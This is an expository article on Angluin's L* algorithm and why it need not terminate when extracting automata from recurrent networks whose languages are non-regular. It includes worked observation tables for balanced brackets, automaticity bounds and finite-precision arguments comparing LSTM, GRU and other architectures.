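# Non-termination of L* when a recurrent network does not implement a regular language

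## What does L* do, and what makes it stop?

L* (read "L star") is an algorithm that learns a finite automaton, a simple kind of state machine, by asking questions about an unknown set of strings. Angluin introduced it in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). If a finite automaton can recognise the set, L* stops after a limited number of questions and returns the smallest correct automaton. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) notes that automata learned this way have helped reveal security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

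*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) applies L* to trained neural networks. The goal is to find a finite automaton that gives the same answers as the network. L* is guaranteed to finish only if such an automaton exists, and training a network does not ensure that one does.

### Networks, automata and Nerode classes

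A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of real numbers, the state vector, and each symbol changes the vector by a fixed rule:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here h_{t−1} is the state vector before the symbol, x_t is a numerical code for the symbol, and g is the update function, whose parameters come from training. A classifier f turns the network into an acceptor by mapping each state vector to "accept" or "reject". The network accepts or rejects a string according to the value of f on the vector reached after the last symbol. It classifies every string over the alphabet, of any length, including the empty string ε.

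The network language is the set of strings that the trained network accepts. The target language is the one its trainers meant it to recognise. The two can differ. Weiss and colleagues found networks that scored 100% on both training and test data for simple languages but still misclassified other strings. L* gets its answers from the network, so it learns about the network language rather than the target language.

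A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, also reads a string symbol by symbol, but its only memory is which of a finite set of states it is in. It has a start state, a fixed next state for each combination of state and symbol, and a subset of states that count as accepting. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it. For example, the strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s form a regular language, because a DFA with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", can accept exactly those strings. It starts in "even so far", which is the accepting state, and changes state only when it reads a 1.

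How many states a language needs depends on how much of the past matters for the future. Let u and v be two prefixes, that is, two possible beginnings of a string. A continuation z tells them apart if exactly one of uz and vz belongs to the language. If no continuation does, u and v are in the same Nerode class:

u ≡ v if and only if, for every z, uz is in L exactly when vz is in L

The example has two classes of prefixes. The prefixes 1 and 0111 are in the same class because each contains an odd number of 1s, so any continuation has the same effect on both. The prefixes ε and 1 are in different classes because the empty continuation separates them.

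By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular if and only if it has finitely many Nerode classes, and its smallest DFA then has exactly one state per class. Björklund, Björklund and Martens, in *Learning Algorithms*, describe the theorem as central to many learning algorithms for regular languages. If a DFA is in the same state after u and after v, it must give the same answer on uz and vz for every z. Prefixes from different classes must therefore lead to different states, so the DFA needs at least as many states as there are classes. If there are finitely many classes, they can themselves serve as the states.

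### The observation table

L* needs a teacher that can answer two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a complete DFA, called the hypothesis, accepts exactly the strings in the language. If it does not, the teacher must return a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis and the language disagree.

L* records the membership answers in an observation table. Each row is labeled with a prefix s and each column with a suffix e, and the cell holds 1 if the string se is in the language and 0 if it is not. The prefixes in the upper group of rows represent states of the hypothesis that L* will build. The lower group contains the one-symbol extensions of those prefixes, which supply the transitions. At the start, ε is the only prefix in the upper group and the only suffix.

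Before L* can read a DFA off the table, the table has to pass two tests.

- It is closed if every row in the lower group also occurs in the upper group. If one does not, some transition leads to a state that the table lacks, and L* moves the prefix with the new row into the upper group.
- It is consistent if any two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after each is extended by the same symbol. If a symbol a breaks this rule, there is a column e in which the extended rows differ, and L* adds the suffix ae as a new column. That column separates the two prefixes.

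Once the table passes both tests, each distinct row in the upper group becomes a state. The row of ε is the start state, a state is accepting if its row has a 1 in the column for ε, and the symbol a leads from the row of s to the row of sa.

*Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton* (Reid and Cao, 2023) shows that L* needs to repair the table only once to learn the language of strings with an even number of 1s. The row for ε contains 1 and the row for the prefix 1 contains 0, so the table is not closed. Moving the prefix 1 to the upper part of the table closes it, and the resulting two-state hypothesis is already correct.

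Björklund and colleagues work through a run that needs a counterexample. Their language contains the strings of a's and b's whose second-to-last letter is b. The strings ε, a and b are not in it, so the first table is all zeros, and the first hypothesis has a single state and rejects every string. The teacher returns the counterexample ba. L* adds ba and its prefixes to the upper group, which then contains ε, b and ba.

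This table is inconsistent. The rows of ε and b are equal, yet after one more a they differ, because a is outside the language and ba is in it. L* adds the column a. Now the row of bb matches nothing in the upper group, so bb moves up as well, and the table is complete:

| Prefix | with suffix ε | with suffix a | Role in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | start state |
| b | 0 | 1 | rejecting state |
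| ba | 1 | 0 | accepting state |
| bb | 1 | 1 | accepting state |
| a | 0 | 0 | from ε, a leads back to ε |
| baa | 0 | 0 | from ba, a leads to ε |
| bab | 0 | 1 | from ba, b leads to b |
| bba | 1 | 0 | from bb, a leads to ba |
| bbb | 1 | 1 | from bb, b leads back to bb |

The four states match the four Nerode classes of the language, one for each possible pair of last letters (a string shorter than two letters is treated as if it had a's in front). The second hypothesis is correct, so the run ends.

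### Why the number of hypotheses has a ceiling

Suppose the language has n Nerode classes. Angluin's termination argument is based on the number of different rows in the upper group, which can only rise and cannot exceed n.

A language has at least as many Nerode classes as the table has different rows. If the rows of two prefixes s and t differ, they differ in some column e, so exactly one of se and te is in the language. The suffix e therefore separates s and t, which puts them in different classes. Two prefixes with equal rows may still be in different classes if no suffix that separates them is among the columns yet. *Learning automata and transducers* (Colcombet, Petrişan and Stabile, 2020) describes a run as a sequence of finer and finer partitions of the strings, which ends at the Nerode classes.

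Each repair increases the number of distinct upper rows. Closing the table adds an upper row that differs from all the others, and restoring consistency adds a column that separates two upper rows that were equal. The number never falls, because L* never deletes a row or a column. It starts at one and cannot exceed n, so L* makes at most n − 1 repairs in the whole run. L* therefore always finishes repairing the table and has a hypothesis to submit.

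A counterexample also increases the number of states in the hypothesis, though the reason is less direct. *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* (Easwaran, 2005) derives this from the fact that any other DFA that agrees with every cell of the table has more states than the hypothesis, unless it is the same machine with its states renamed. When the teacher returns a counterexample w, the table keeps its old cells, so the next hypothesis still agrees with them. It also gives the right answer on w, which the previous hypothesis did not, so it is a different machine and must have more states.

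Each hypothesis thus has more states than the one before, and none can have more than n, the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language. L* therefore produces at most n hypotheses, of which at most n − 1 are wrong. A hypothesis with n states must be correct, because the smallest DFA also has n states and also fits the table.

The number of states added per round varies. In the run above, one counterexample took the hypothesis from one state to four. Colcombet and colleagues give an example with the smallest possible increase, one state. The target language contains only the string a. The first hypothesis has two states and accepts every string of an odd number of a's. The counterexample aaa leads to a second hypothesis with three states, which is correct.

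A later variant of L*, due to Rivest and Schapire, finds the place in the counterexample that reveals the new class. The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* base their proof on this variant. Each state of the hypothesis has one representative prefix. The learner runs the hypothesis on the counterexample w. After i symbols, it replaces the part already read with the representative of the current state, keeps the rest of w, and asks a membership query about the resulting string.

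At i = 0 this string is w itself, so the answer is correct for w. After the last symbol, the string is just the representative of the final state, and the answer matches the hypothesis's wrong classification of w, so the answer must flip somewhere in between. At that point, the hypothesis puts the old representative followed by the next symbol in the same state as the new representative, but the unread remainder of w distinguishes the two. The old representative followed by the next symbol therefore belongs to a class that no representative covered.

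For the counterexample ba above, the flip comes at the first symbol. The string ba is in the language, but replacing b by ε leaves a, which is not. So b and ε belong to different classes and the suffix a separates them, as the inconsistent table also showed. A binary search finds the flip with a number of queries logarithmic in the length of w. In this variant each counterexample directly contributes only one new prefix, so the same string can be a counterexample again. In the notes' example, where the number of b's must be 3 modulo 4, the string bbb refutes two hypotheses in a row.

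All these versions of the proof need n to be finite, but no step of L* uses n. This is visible in Mascherbauer and Aichernig's implementation in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Anyone who supplies a teacher to their program must attach a proof that the teacher's language is regular. The termination proof then uses n as the size of a set known to be finite. The definition of n is marked "noncomputable", which means that n can be used in Lean proofs but the running program cannot calculate it.

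A trained network comes with no proof that its language is regular. If the language has infinitely many Nerode classes, every step above still holds except the upper bound on the number of states.

### A network as the teacher

Running the network on a string answers a membership query exactly. Equivalence queries are harder, because the hypothesis and the network would have to agree on infinitely many strings, and Weiss and colleagues consider an exact test likely to be intractable. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, instead draw random strings and accept the hypothesis if it agrees with the network on all of them. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of state vectors into finitely many regions, build a second automaton from the regions, and compare that automaton with the hypothesis. When the two disagree on a string, they run the network on it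 to find out which is wrong, and then either return a counterexample or divide the regions more finely.

Both substitutes return only genuine counterexamples, because the network itself has classified the string, but they cannot guarantee that an accepted hypothesis is correct. Mascherbauer and Aichernig prove that L* terminates if the language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, and that the resulting DFA is no larger than the smallest correct one. Whether that DFA is correct depends on the teacher never accepting a wrong hypothesis. Their own example teacher checks each hypothesis on 500 random words, so its counterexamples are genuine but it can accept a wrong hypothesis. For a network with a regular language, then, the limit of n hypotheses still holds with approximate equivalence queries, but L* may stop too early, at a DFA that is too small.

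## Why does L* never stop when the language is not regular?

L* stops only when the teacher accepts a hypothesis. If the network's language is not regular, every hypothesis is wrong, and a teacher that never misses an error rejects them all. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge in the extended version of their paper that a DFA may be unable to represent what the network has learned, because some recurrent architectures can count.

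### Why every hypothesis fails

A correct DFA needs at least one state for each Nerode class. If the network's language has infinitely many classes, every hypothesis has too few states and puts two prefixes from different classes in the same state. For some continuation, the network accepts one of the extended prefixes and rejects the other. The hypothesis gives both strings the same label, so it is wrong on one of them.

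The hypothesis DFA is wrong on infinitely many strings. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a DFA with extra states could handle those strings as exceptions, and the language would be regular.

A perfect teacher therefore always has a counterexample to return, and each counterexample still adds at least one state. That part of the termination argument does not depend on n, the number of classes. So the tenth hypothesis has at least ten states, the thousandth has at least a thousand, and there is no last one. (Infinitely many classes require exact real numbers in the state vector; a real computer rounds them, which leaves a finite but enormous number of possible vectors.)

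The same difficulty arises when the teacher is not a neural network. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) uses L* to verify pairs of programs that exchange messages. L* learns an assumption about one program, ideally the set of all action sequences that are safe alongside the other program. When the programs compute with numbers, that set may not be regular. Frenkel and colleagues still guarantee that their method terminates whenever the verification succeeds, because the teacher accepts any assumption that is good enough for the proof and L* does not have to find the ideal one. L* cannot stop early in this way when extracting from a network if the goal is a DFA that agrees with the network on every string.

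### Every round still ends

For a regular language, n also limits the number of repairs that L* makes to its table. A non-regular language has no such limit, but a different count rules out endless repairs to any one table, so L* always reaches its next hypothesis.

A row is a list of 0s and 1s with one entry per suffix, so a table with c suffixes has at most 2^c different rows. Each time L* closes the table, it adds a row to the upper group that differs from every row already there, so it can do this fewer than 2^c times.

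A new suffix raises this limit, so a round is sure to end only if the number of new suffixes is finite too. L* adds a suffix only to separate two upper prefixes that have equal rows. Closing the table never creates such a pair, because the prefix that moves up has a row that differs from every upper row. A counterexample of length ℓ can create such pairs, because it adds up to ℓ prefixes to the upper group at once, and some of their rows may be the same. Let the surplus be the number of upper prefixes minus the number of different upper rows. Closing leaves the surplus unchanged, and every new suffix lowers it by at least one. Within a round, L* therefore adds only finitely many suffixes, with finitely many closing steps between them, and then submits a hypothesis.

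The round can still be very long. One example is the language of strings of a's and b's whose twentieth-to-last letter is b. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything, and the teacher can return b followed by nineteen a's. To separate the prefix b from ε, L* needs a suffix of nineteen letters, which it reaches after adding one of every shorter length. Together, these suffixes identify each of the last twenty letters of a prefix. L* must then find all 2^20 (1,048,576) different rows before it can submit its second hypothesis. This language is regular, so a long wait between two hypotheses does not mean that the language has infinitely many classes.

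### Balanced brackets by hand

A simple example of an endless run uses strings of opening and closing brackets. A string is in the language if every bracket has a partner, as in `()`, `(())` and `()(())`. The empty string is also in the language.

The Nerode class of a prefix that can still be completed depends only on how many brackets are open. Adding k closing brackets completes a prefix with k open brackets but not one with any other number open, so each k = 0, 1, 2, … has its own class. One more class contains the dead prefixes, such as `)`, which no continuation can complete.

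L* starts with ε as its only upper prefix and its only suffix. The row of `(` contains 0 and the row of ε contains 1, so L* moves `(` to the upper group. That closes the table:

| Prefix | with suffix ε | Role in the first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | start state, accepting |
| `(` | 0 | rejecting state |
| `)` | 0 | from ε, `)` leads to `(` |
| `((` | 0 | from `(`, `(` leads back to `(` |
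| `()` | 1 | from `(`, `)` leads to ε |

With a single suffix, L* cannot distinguish an open bracket from a dead prefix, so the hypothesis puts `(` and `)` in the same state. A closing bracket leads from that state back to the start, so the hypothesis accepts `))`. This is its only error on strings of up to two brackets.

The teacher returns `))`, and L* adds `)` and `))` to the upper group. Now `(` and `)` have equal rows, but after one more closing bracket they differ, since `()` is balanced and `))` is not. L* adds the suffix `)`:

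| Prefix | with suffix ε | with suffix `)` | Role in the second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | start state, nothing open |
| `(` | 0 | 1 | one bracket open |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | dead |
| `))` | 0 | 0 | same state as `)` |
| `((` | 0 | 0 | from `(`, `(` leads to the dead state |
| `()` | 1 | 0 | from `(`, `)` leads to ε |
| `)(`, `))(`, `)))` | 0 | 0 | the dead state leads to itself |

The second hypothesis has three states and accepts ε, `()`, `()()` and so on. It is correct as long as brackets nest no deeper than one level. It goes wrong at `((`. Two closing brackets would complete this prefix, but the longest suffix in the table has only one, so the prefix looks dead from its row.

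The shortest error is `(())`. When L* adds this string and its prefixes, `((` and `)` have equal rows, but a closing bracket turns them into `(()`, which one more closing bracket completes, and `))`, which nothing completes. L* adds the suffix `))`. In the table below, only the first prefix with each row appears, plus the transition that goes wrong:

| Prefix | with suffix ε | with suffix `)` | with suffix `))` | Role in the third hypothesis |
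|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | 0 | start state, nothing open |
| `(` | 0 | 1 | 0 | one bracket open |
| `((` | 0 | 0 | 1 | two brackets open |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| `(((` | 0 | 0 | 0 | from `((`, `(` leads to the dead state |

The third hypothesis has four states and is correct to depth 2. The next error is `((()))`. In general, the hypothesis with k + 2 states has one state for each number of open brackets from 0 to k, plus one dead state, and is correct to nesting depth k. Its shortest error is k + 1 opening brackets followed by k + 1 closing ones, with length 2k + 2. The formula also fits the first hypothesis, with k = 0, although that hypothesis accepts a string it should reject and all later ones reject strings they should accept.

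Each round here adds one suffix and one state, as also happens in recorded runs on trained networks. Growing by only one state depends on the teacher returning the shortest counterexample. If the teacher had answered the second hypothesis with fifty opening brackets followed by fifty closing ones, L* would have added suffixes of up to fifty closing brackets and gone from three states to 52 in a single round. Weiss and colleagues found in their experiments on networks that long counterexamples often made the hypothesis much larger without making it generalise well, so they return the shortest counterexample available.

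### In what sense the hypotheses converge

No hypothesis in the bracket run is correct, but for any given string, all hypotheses from some point on classify it correctly. This eventual agreement on each string holds for every language if the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample.

For any length n, there are finitely many strings of length at most n (2^(n+1) − 1 if the alphabet has two letters). Each can be a counterexample only once, because the table then holds the network's output for it and every later hypothesis agrees with the table. A later hypothesis may get a short string wrong that an earlier one had right, if that string is not in the table, but the teacher then returns a counterexample of at most that length, which leaves fewer short strings that can still be counterexamples. Eventually every counterexample is longer than n. Because the teacher always returns a shortest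 counterexample, every hypothesis from then on is correct on all strings up to length n.

In Rivest and Schapire's variant of L*, the same string can refute several hypotheses. This does not prevent convergence, because each time the string refutes a hypothesis, the algorithm adds one of the string's suffixes that is not already in the table. A string of length ℓ has only ℓ − 1 nonempty proper suffixes, so it can refute at most ℓ − 1 hypotheses.

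The errors never run out. Every hypothesis still misclassifies infinitely many strings, and what improves is the length of the shortest one.

Even this weak kind of convergence can fail when the teacher returns arbitrary counterexamples. Add a third letter c to the bracket alphabet, and let the language consist of the balanced strings and the string ccc. Suppose the teacher returns the same counterexamples as before: `))`, `(())`, `((()))` and so on. All of them are genuine, and the run never ends, but L* never queries ccc. The prefix c has a 0 under every suffix in the table, just like `)`, so each hypothesis from the second on treats c as dead and wrongly rejects ccc. A teacher that looked for the shortest error would have returned ccc for the second hypothesis.

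Weiss and colleagues' teacher returns the shortest counterexample it finds. Its search relies on an approximate division of the network's state vectors into regions and can miss a shorter one, so their runs are not guaranteed to converge.

The order of counterexamples matters even more to a learner that cannot ask membership queries. Ibarra and Jiang (1988), in *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, studied learners that can only submit hypotheses and receive counterexamples. Such a learner cannot learn all regular languages in polynomial time if the teacher may return any counterexample. Ibarra and Jiang showed that the problem is no easier when the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample, but that polynomial time is enough when the teacher always returns the lexicographically first one. There may be several shortest counterexamples for the teacher to choose from, but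 only one comes first in a complete ordering, and the learner then also knows that the hypothesis is right on every earlier string.

Ibarra and Jiang's method needed on the order of |Σ|n³ smallest counterexamples, where |Σ| is the number of letters in the alphabet and n is the number of states in the DFA. Birkendorf, Böker and Simon reduced this to fewer than |Σ|n² in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Smallest Counterexamples*. Both limits depend on n, so neither applies to a non-regular language, which has no DFA. A well-chosen order of counterexamples improves the intermediate hypotheses, but L* still never stops.

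An imperfect teacher can make L* stop by missing an error in the hypothesis. The bracket hypothesis with 11 states is correct to depth 9. Of the 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 brackets, it misclassifies only one: ten opening brackets followed by ten closing brackets. If each test draws 500 of these strings uniformly at random, about one test in 4,200 will include that string. In the other tests, the teacher accepts the hypothesis and L* stops. So L* stopping with an approximate teacher does not prove that the network's language is regular.

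### How fast the automata must grow

Shallit (2000), in *Automaticity and Rationality*, defines the automaticity A(n) of a language as the smallest number of states in any DFA that agrees with the language on all strings of length at most n. The DFA may do anything on longer strings. A hypothesis therefore needs at least A(n) states to be right on all strings up to length n.

A(n) can be calculated without building automata. Two prefixes u and v are n-dissimilar if some continuation z puts exactly one of uz and vz in the language, with neither string longer than n. This is the Nerode condition with a limit on length. In *Automaticity III*, Glaister and Shallit state that A(n) equals the size of the largest set of pairwise n-dissimilar prefixes, a result they credit to Kaneps and Freivalds. They also cite a 1996 paper by Shallit and Breitbart for the fact that a language is regular if and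 only if A(n) is bounded.

For balanced brackets, the prefixes with 0, 1, …, k opening brackets and the dead prefix `)` make k + 2 prefixes in total. When k ≥ 1, strings of length at most 2k are enough to separate any two of them, so A(2k) is at least k + 2. The hypothesis with k + 2 states is correct on all strings up to length 2k + 1, so A(2k + 1) is at most k + 2. Since A(n) never decreases as n grows, both values are exactly k + 2. So in the bracket run, L* produces the smallest possible DFA for the length up to which it is correct.

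A(n) is the minimum size of the hypothesis, and L* can produce a much larger one. For the language that depends on the twentieth-to-last letter, 22 states are enough for all strings up to length 20, because the DFA only has to check that the first letter is b and then count to twenty. L* went straight from one state to over a million because its table also contained longer strings.

Languages differ enormously in how fast this minimum rises:

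| Language | States needed up to length n | For n = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| even number of 1s (regular) | 2, for n ≥ 1 | 2 |
| balanced brackets | n/2 + 2, rounded down, for n ≥ 1 | 22 |
| as many 0s as 1s | n + 1 | 41 |
| any string of 0s and 1s written twice in a row | at least 2^(n/2), for even n | at least 1,048,576 |

The value for equal numbers of 0s and 1s comes from Shallit. It is about twice the value for brackets because a prefix with a surplus of either symbol can still be extended to a string in the language, whereas a prefix with too many closing brackets cannot. For repeated strings, Glaister and Shallit observe that any two different first halves of equal length are dissimilar, since only one of them matches a given second half. A DFA therefore needs a separate state for each first half. They also construct, for every whole number k, a language whose automaticity grows in proportion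 to n^k. Over a two-letter alphabet, no language needs more than roughly 2^(n+2)/n states.

In 1967, Karp published a theorem on how slowly A(n) can grow when a language is not regular. In Shallit's formulation, A(n) ≥ (n + 3)/2 for infinitely many n. The bound is the best possible, since the theorem becomes false if we replace the 2 with any smaller positive number or the 3 with any larger number. Balanced brackets meet the bound exactly at every odd n, so by this measure they are about as easy to approximate as a non-regular language can be.

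The proof is short. It uses a result that goes back to Moore: if two DFAs with p and q states do not accept the same language, they already disagree on some string of length at most p + q − 2. Suppose that A(n + 1) is larger than A(n). Take a smallest DFA that is right up to length n and a smallest one that is right up to length n + 1. They agree on all strings up to length n. They cannot accept the same language, because the first would then be right up to length n + 1 with too few states. So the shortest string on which they disagree has length at least n + 1, and by Moore's result at most A(n) + A(n + 1) − 2. It follows that

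A(n) + A(n + 1) ≥ n + 3

A(n) and A(n + 1) are whole numbers, so if both were below Karp's bound, A(n) would be at most (n + 2)/2 and A(n + 1) at most (n + 3)/2. Their sum would then be at most n + 2.5, which is too small. So the bound holds at n or at n + 1 whenever A(n) rises, which happens infinitely often for a non-regular language.

A lower bound on A(n) that holds for infinitely many n can still fail over very long ranges of n. *Automaticity II* (Pomerance, Robson and Shallit, 1995) gives an exact formula for A(n) when the alphabet has a single letter. For example, the strings of a's whose lengths are 1, 10, 10^10 and so on, each length being ten to the power of the one before, form a non-regular language. A DFA with 12 states, which accepts only the strings of length 1 and 10, is right on every string up to length 9,999,999,999. To be right on strings of length 10^10 as well, a DFA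 needs at least 9,999,999,992 states, according to the formula.

For a network, A(n) can be computed directly when n is small. Shallit notes that a simple algorithm finds A(n) from the answers on all strings of length at most n, which for two letters and n = 20 means running the network about two million times. Any DFA that matches the network on those strings must have at least A(n) states, whichever extraction method produces it. The language may still be non-regular even if A(n) stops rising within that range. For example, the count for the strings of a's stays at 12 for almost ten billion lengths.

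## Is a network on a real computer not a finite-state machine anyway?

Yes, because a computer rounds the numbers in the state vector. The network's language is therefore regular, and L* with a perfect teacher must eventually stop. But the number of possible vectors is so large that this guarantee doesn't help in planning an actual run.

### The automaton inside the computer

Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, prove that the language is regular by constructing a DFA. A network that stores m numbers of k bits each has 2^(mk) possible state vectors, and each vector becomes a state of the DFA. On symbol x, the DFA moves from vector h to g(h, x), the vector that the network would compute next. A state is accepting if the classifier accepts its vector. This DFA agrees with the network on every string.

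Their theorem concerns simple recurrent networks, but the construction works for any network with a state of fixed size, as long as the same vector and symbol always produce the same next vector. Korsky and Berwick also prove the converse, that a simple network can simulate any DFA using one hidden unit for each combination of state and letter. At fixed precision, these networks therefore recognise exactly the regular languages.

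The DFA can be enormous. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent architecture, carries two vectors per layer, an output vector and a memory vector. With two layers of hidden size 50, it carries 2 × 2 × 50 = 200 numbers. At 32 bits each, they take up 6,400 bits, which allows up to 2^6400 bit patterns, a number with 1,927 digits.

This is only an upper limit. The network never reaches most of these patterns, whatever string it reads, and it may behave identically from then on after reaching any of many others. Two states are enough to recognize the strings with an even number of 1s, however many bits the network uses.

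A perfect teacher for such a network exists in principle. If the network has p possible vectors and the hypothesis has q states, then by Moore's result the teacher can stop after trying every string up to length p + q − 2. With p near 2^6400, no computer could finish the test. Fixed precision does not make comparisons easy in related problems either. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) compares probabilistic automata with networks that assign weights to strings. Even approximating the largest difference between the two on a finite set of strings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

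### A counter that sticks at 2^24

The finite limit changes little in practice, as the balanced brackets show. Suppose a network stores the number of open brackets in one 32-bit floating-point number, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one, and another unit records whether the count has ever gone below zero.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but not 2^24 + 1. Adding 1 to 2^24 rounds back to 2^24, so the counter stops increasing. If the network reads 2^24 + 1 opening brackets and then 2^24 closing ones, its counter returns to zero and it accepts an unbalanced string.

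The network's language is therefore regular, with one class for each count from 0 to 2^24 and one for the dead prefixes, 16,777,218 in total. If the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample, L* adds one state per round, so it needs more than 16 million rounds. Until L* builds the last hypothesis, the run is identical to the endless run on true balanced brackets, because the two languages differ only on strings of more than 2^25 symbols. The final table has about 16.8 million suffixes and at least 33.5 million prefixes. At one bit per cell, the table would take up about 70 terabytes.

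In practice, "L* does not terminate" means that the network has more distinguishable classes than L* can find within any available budget. A run that stops at a few thousand states proceeds the same way whether the network has 16 million classes or infinitely many.

The size of the smallest DFA depends on the number format. A 64-bit floating-point counter stops increasing at 2^53, about nine quadrillion. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the same counter stops at 256. The smallest DFA then has only 258 states, and L* could plausibly find it. The same weights can therefore define different network languages under different hardware settings.

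### What different architectures can remember

Every network on a real computer is a finite-state machine, so theorists who want to compare architectures have to idealise them. Their results depend on how many bits they let each value have and whether they let the network keep computing after the last symbol.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) show in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks with exact rational numbers and unlimited extra steps can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. About 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether its language is regular, so no general test can predict whether L* would stop.

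In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, a separate paper from their work on extraction, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) explain why this result has little bearing on networks in use. The Turing-machine constructions read the whole input into the state before they start to compute, whereas ordinary networks take one step per symbol. The constructions also store a stack of symbols in a single number g. To push a 0, the network replaces g with g/4 + 1/4, and about 15 such steps exhaust the precision of a 32-bit number.

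With unlimited precision, a network can go beyond regular languages without extra computing time. Korsky and Berwick consider networks that take only one step per symbol and use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values by zero. With arbitrary precision, such a network can recognise every context-free language, the kind that a finite automaton with a stack can handle. Their construction stores the open brackets as the digits of a fraction. In its simplest form, with two types of bracket, opening one type halves the number, and opening the other halves it and adds 1/2. The matching closing bracket reverses the step. Each additional level of nesting therefore needs more bits.

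Even a shallow 32-bit stack corresponds to a large DFA. With two types of bracket, there are 65,535 possible stacks of up to 15 symbols, and a DFA needs a separate state for each. With three types and a depth of 20, the number exceeds five billion. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) studies languages like these, whose nesting depth is limited, and assumes a fixed number of bits per value, regardless of depth or string length. These languages are all regular, but their DFAs may be too large for L* to finish in practice.

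Counting requires much less precision than a stack, and here the architectures differ. Weiss and colleagues compare them with one step per symbol and what they call finite precision. An LSTM updates each value c in its memory vector by the rule

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · u_t

where the gates f_t and i_t lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed change u_t lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, the network can add or subtract 1 at each symbol. All of these are extreme values, which makes the counter fairly easy to learn and keep stable.

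The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, replaces each value with a weighted average of the old value and a new one between −1 and 1. Its values therefore stay in that range, and it can count higher only by distinguishing ever smaller differences. A simple network with tanh activation has the same restriction. One with ReLU activation can count with one unit for increases and another for decreases, although such networks are hard to train. Weiss and colleagues conclude that LSTMs and ReLU networks are strictly stronger than GRUs and tanh networks, which can recognise only regular languages.

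This seems to contradict Korsky and Berwick's proof that finite-precision ReLU networks are no stronger than finite automata, but the two papers define finite precision differently. Korsky and Berwick fix the number of bits, so a counter has a largest value. Weiss and colleagues let the counters be whole numbers that grow without limit, and rule out only ever finer fractions.

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, explicitly assumes that on a string of length n, each value may have a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to count to n. The network again takes one step per symbol. Merrill also simplifies the network by multiplying all its weights by an ever larger factor. In the limit, every gate is fully open or fully closed, and every tanh unit outputs −1 or 1. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, call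 such a network saturated and classify architectures by how the number of configurations they can reach grows with string length.

For a memory of just two units, the counts after 100 symbols already differ widely. A binary stack is included for comparison:

| Type of memory | Possible configurations after 100 symbols | Memory needed for length n |
|---|---|---|
| saturated tanh network, two units | at most 4 | constant |
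| saturated GRU, two units | at most 9 | constant |
| saturated LSTM, two memory values | at most 201² = 40,401 | proportional to log n |
| stack of 0s and 1s | up to 2^101 − 1 | proportional to n |

These counts limit the size of the automaton, because two prefixes that lead to the same configuration are in the same Nerode class. A saturated GRU with k units has at most 3^k configurations, so its language is regular and L* with a perfect teacher must stop. A saturated LSTM has no such fixed limit, but the DFA needed to match it up to length n grows only polynomially with n.

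The same count shows that an LSTM cannot recognize the language of strings that consist of a word, a marker and the same word reversed. A two-letter alphabet gives 2^m words of length m, which for large m is more than the number of configurations. Two different words must then lead to the same configuration, so the network accepts the same endings after both, although each word requires a different one. Weiss and colleagues prove this for counter machines, and Merrill reaches the same conclusion for saturated LSTMs.

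These results do not guarantee that L* will finish quickly on every GRU. Merrill warns that trained networks can use strategies that saturation rules out, and found tanh networks and GRUs that counted past 2,000. L* can run for thousands of rounds on such a network even though the network's saturated version has only a few states.

Some architectures also have a memory outside the state vector. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) points out that the neural Turing machine, a network with an external tape, is no more powerful at finite precision than a finite automaton, because its tape does not grow with the input. The paper also proves that recurrent networks with a particular kind of stack can recognise all context-free languages. If the memory can grow with the input, the number of bits in the fixed state vector no longer limits the number of states.

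### When noise forces the language to be regular

Random noise, like limited precision, can make a network finite-state. Other work shows that even a network that computes with exact real numbers can recognize only regular languages when random noise is added to those numbers.

Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its state vectors to mirror the states of the smallest DFA. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a textbook chapter on such networks, gives the condition for a robust computation: each DFA state has its own region of vectors, the regions do not overlap, and each has a nonempty interior, which leaves room for small disturbances. Casey also concluded that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations, because a bounded space has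 room for only finitely many such regions.

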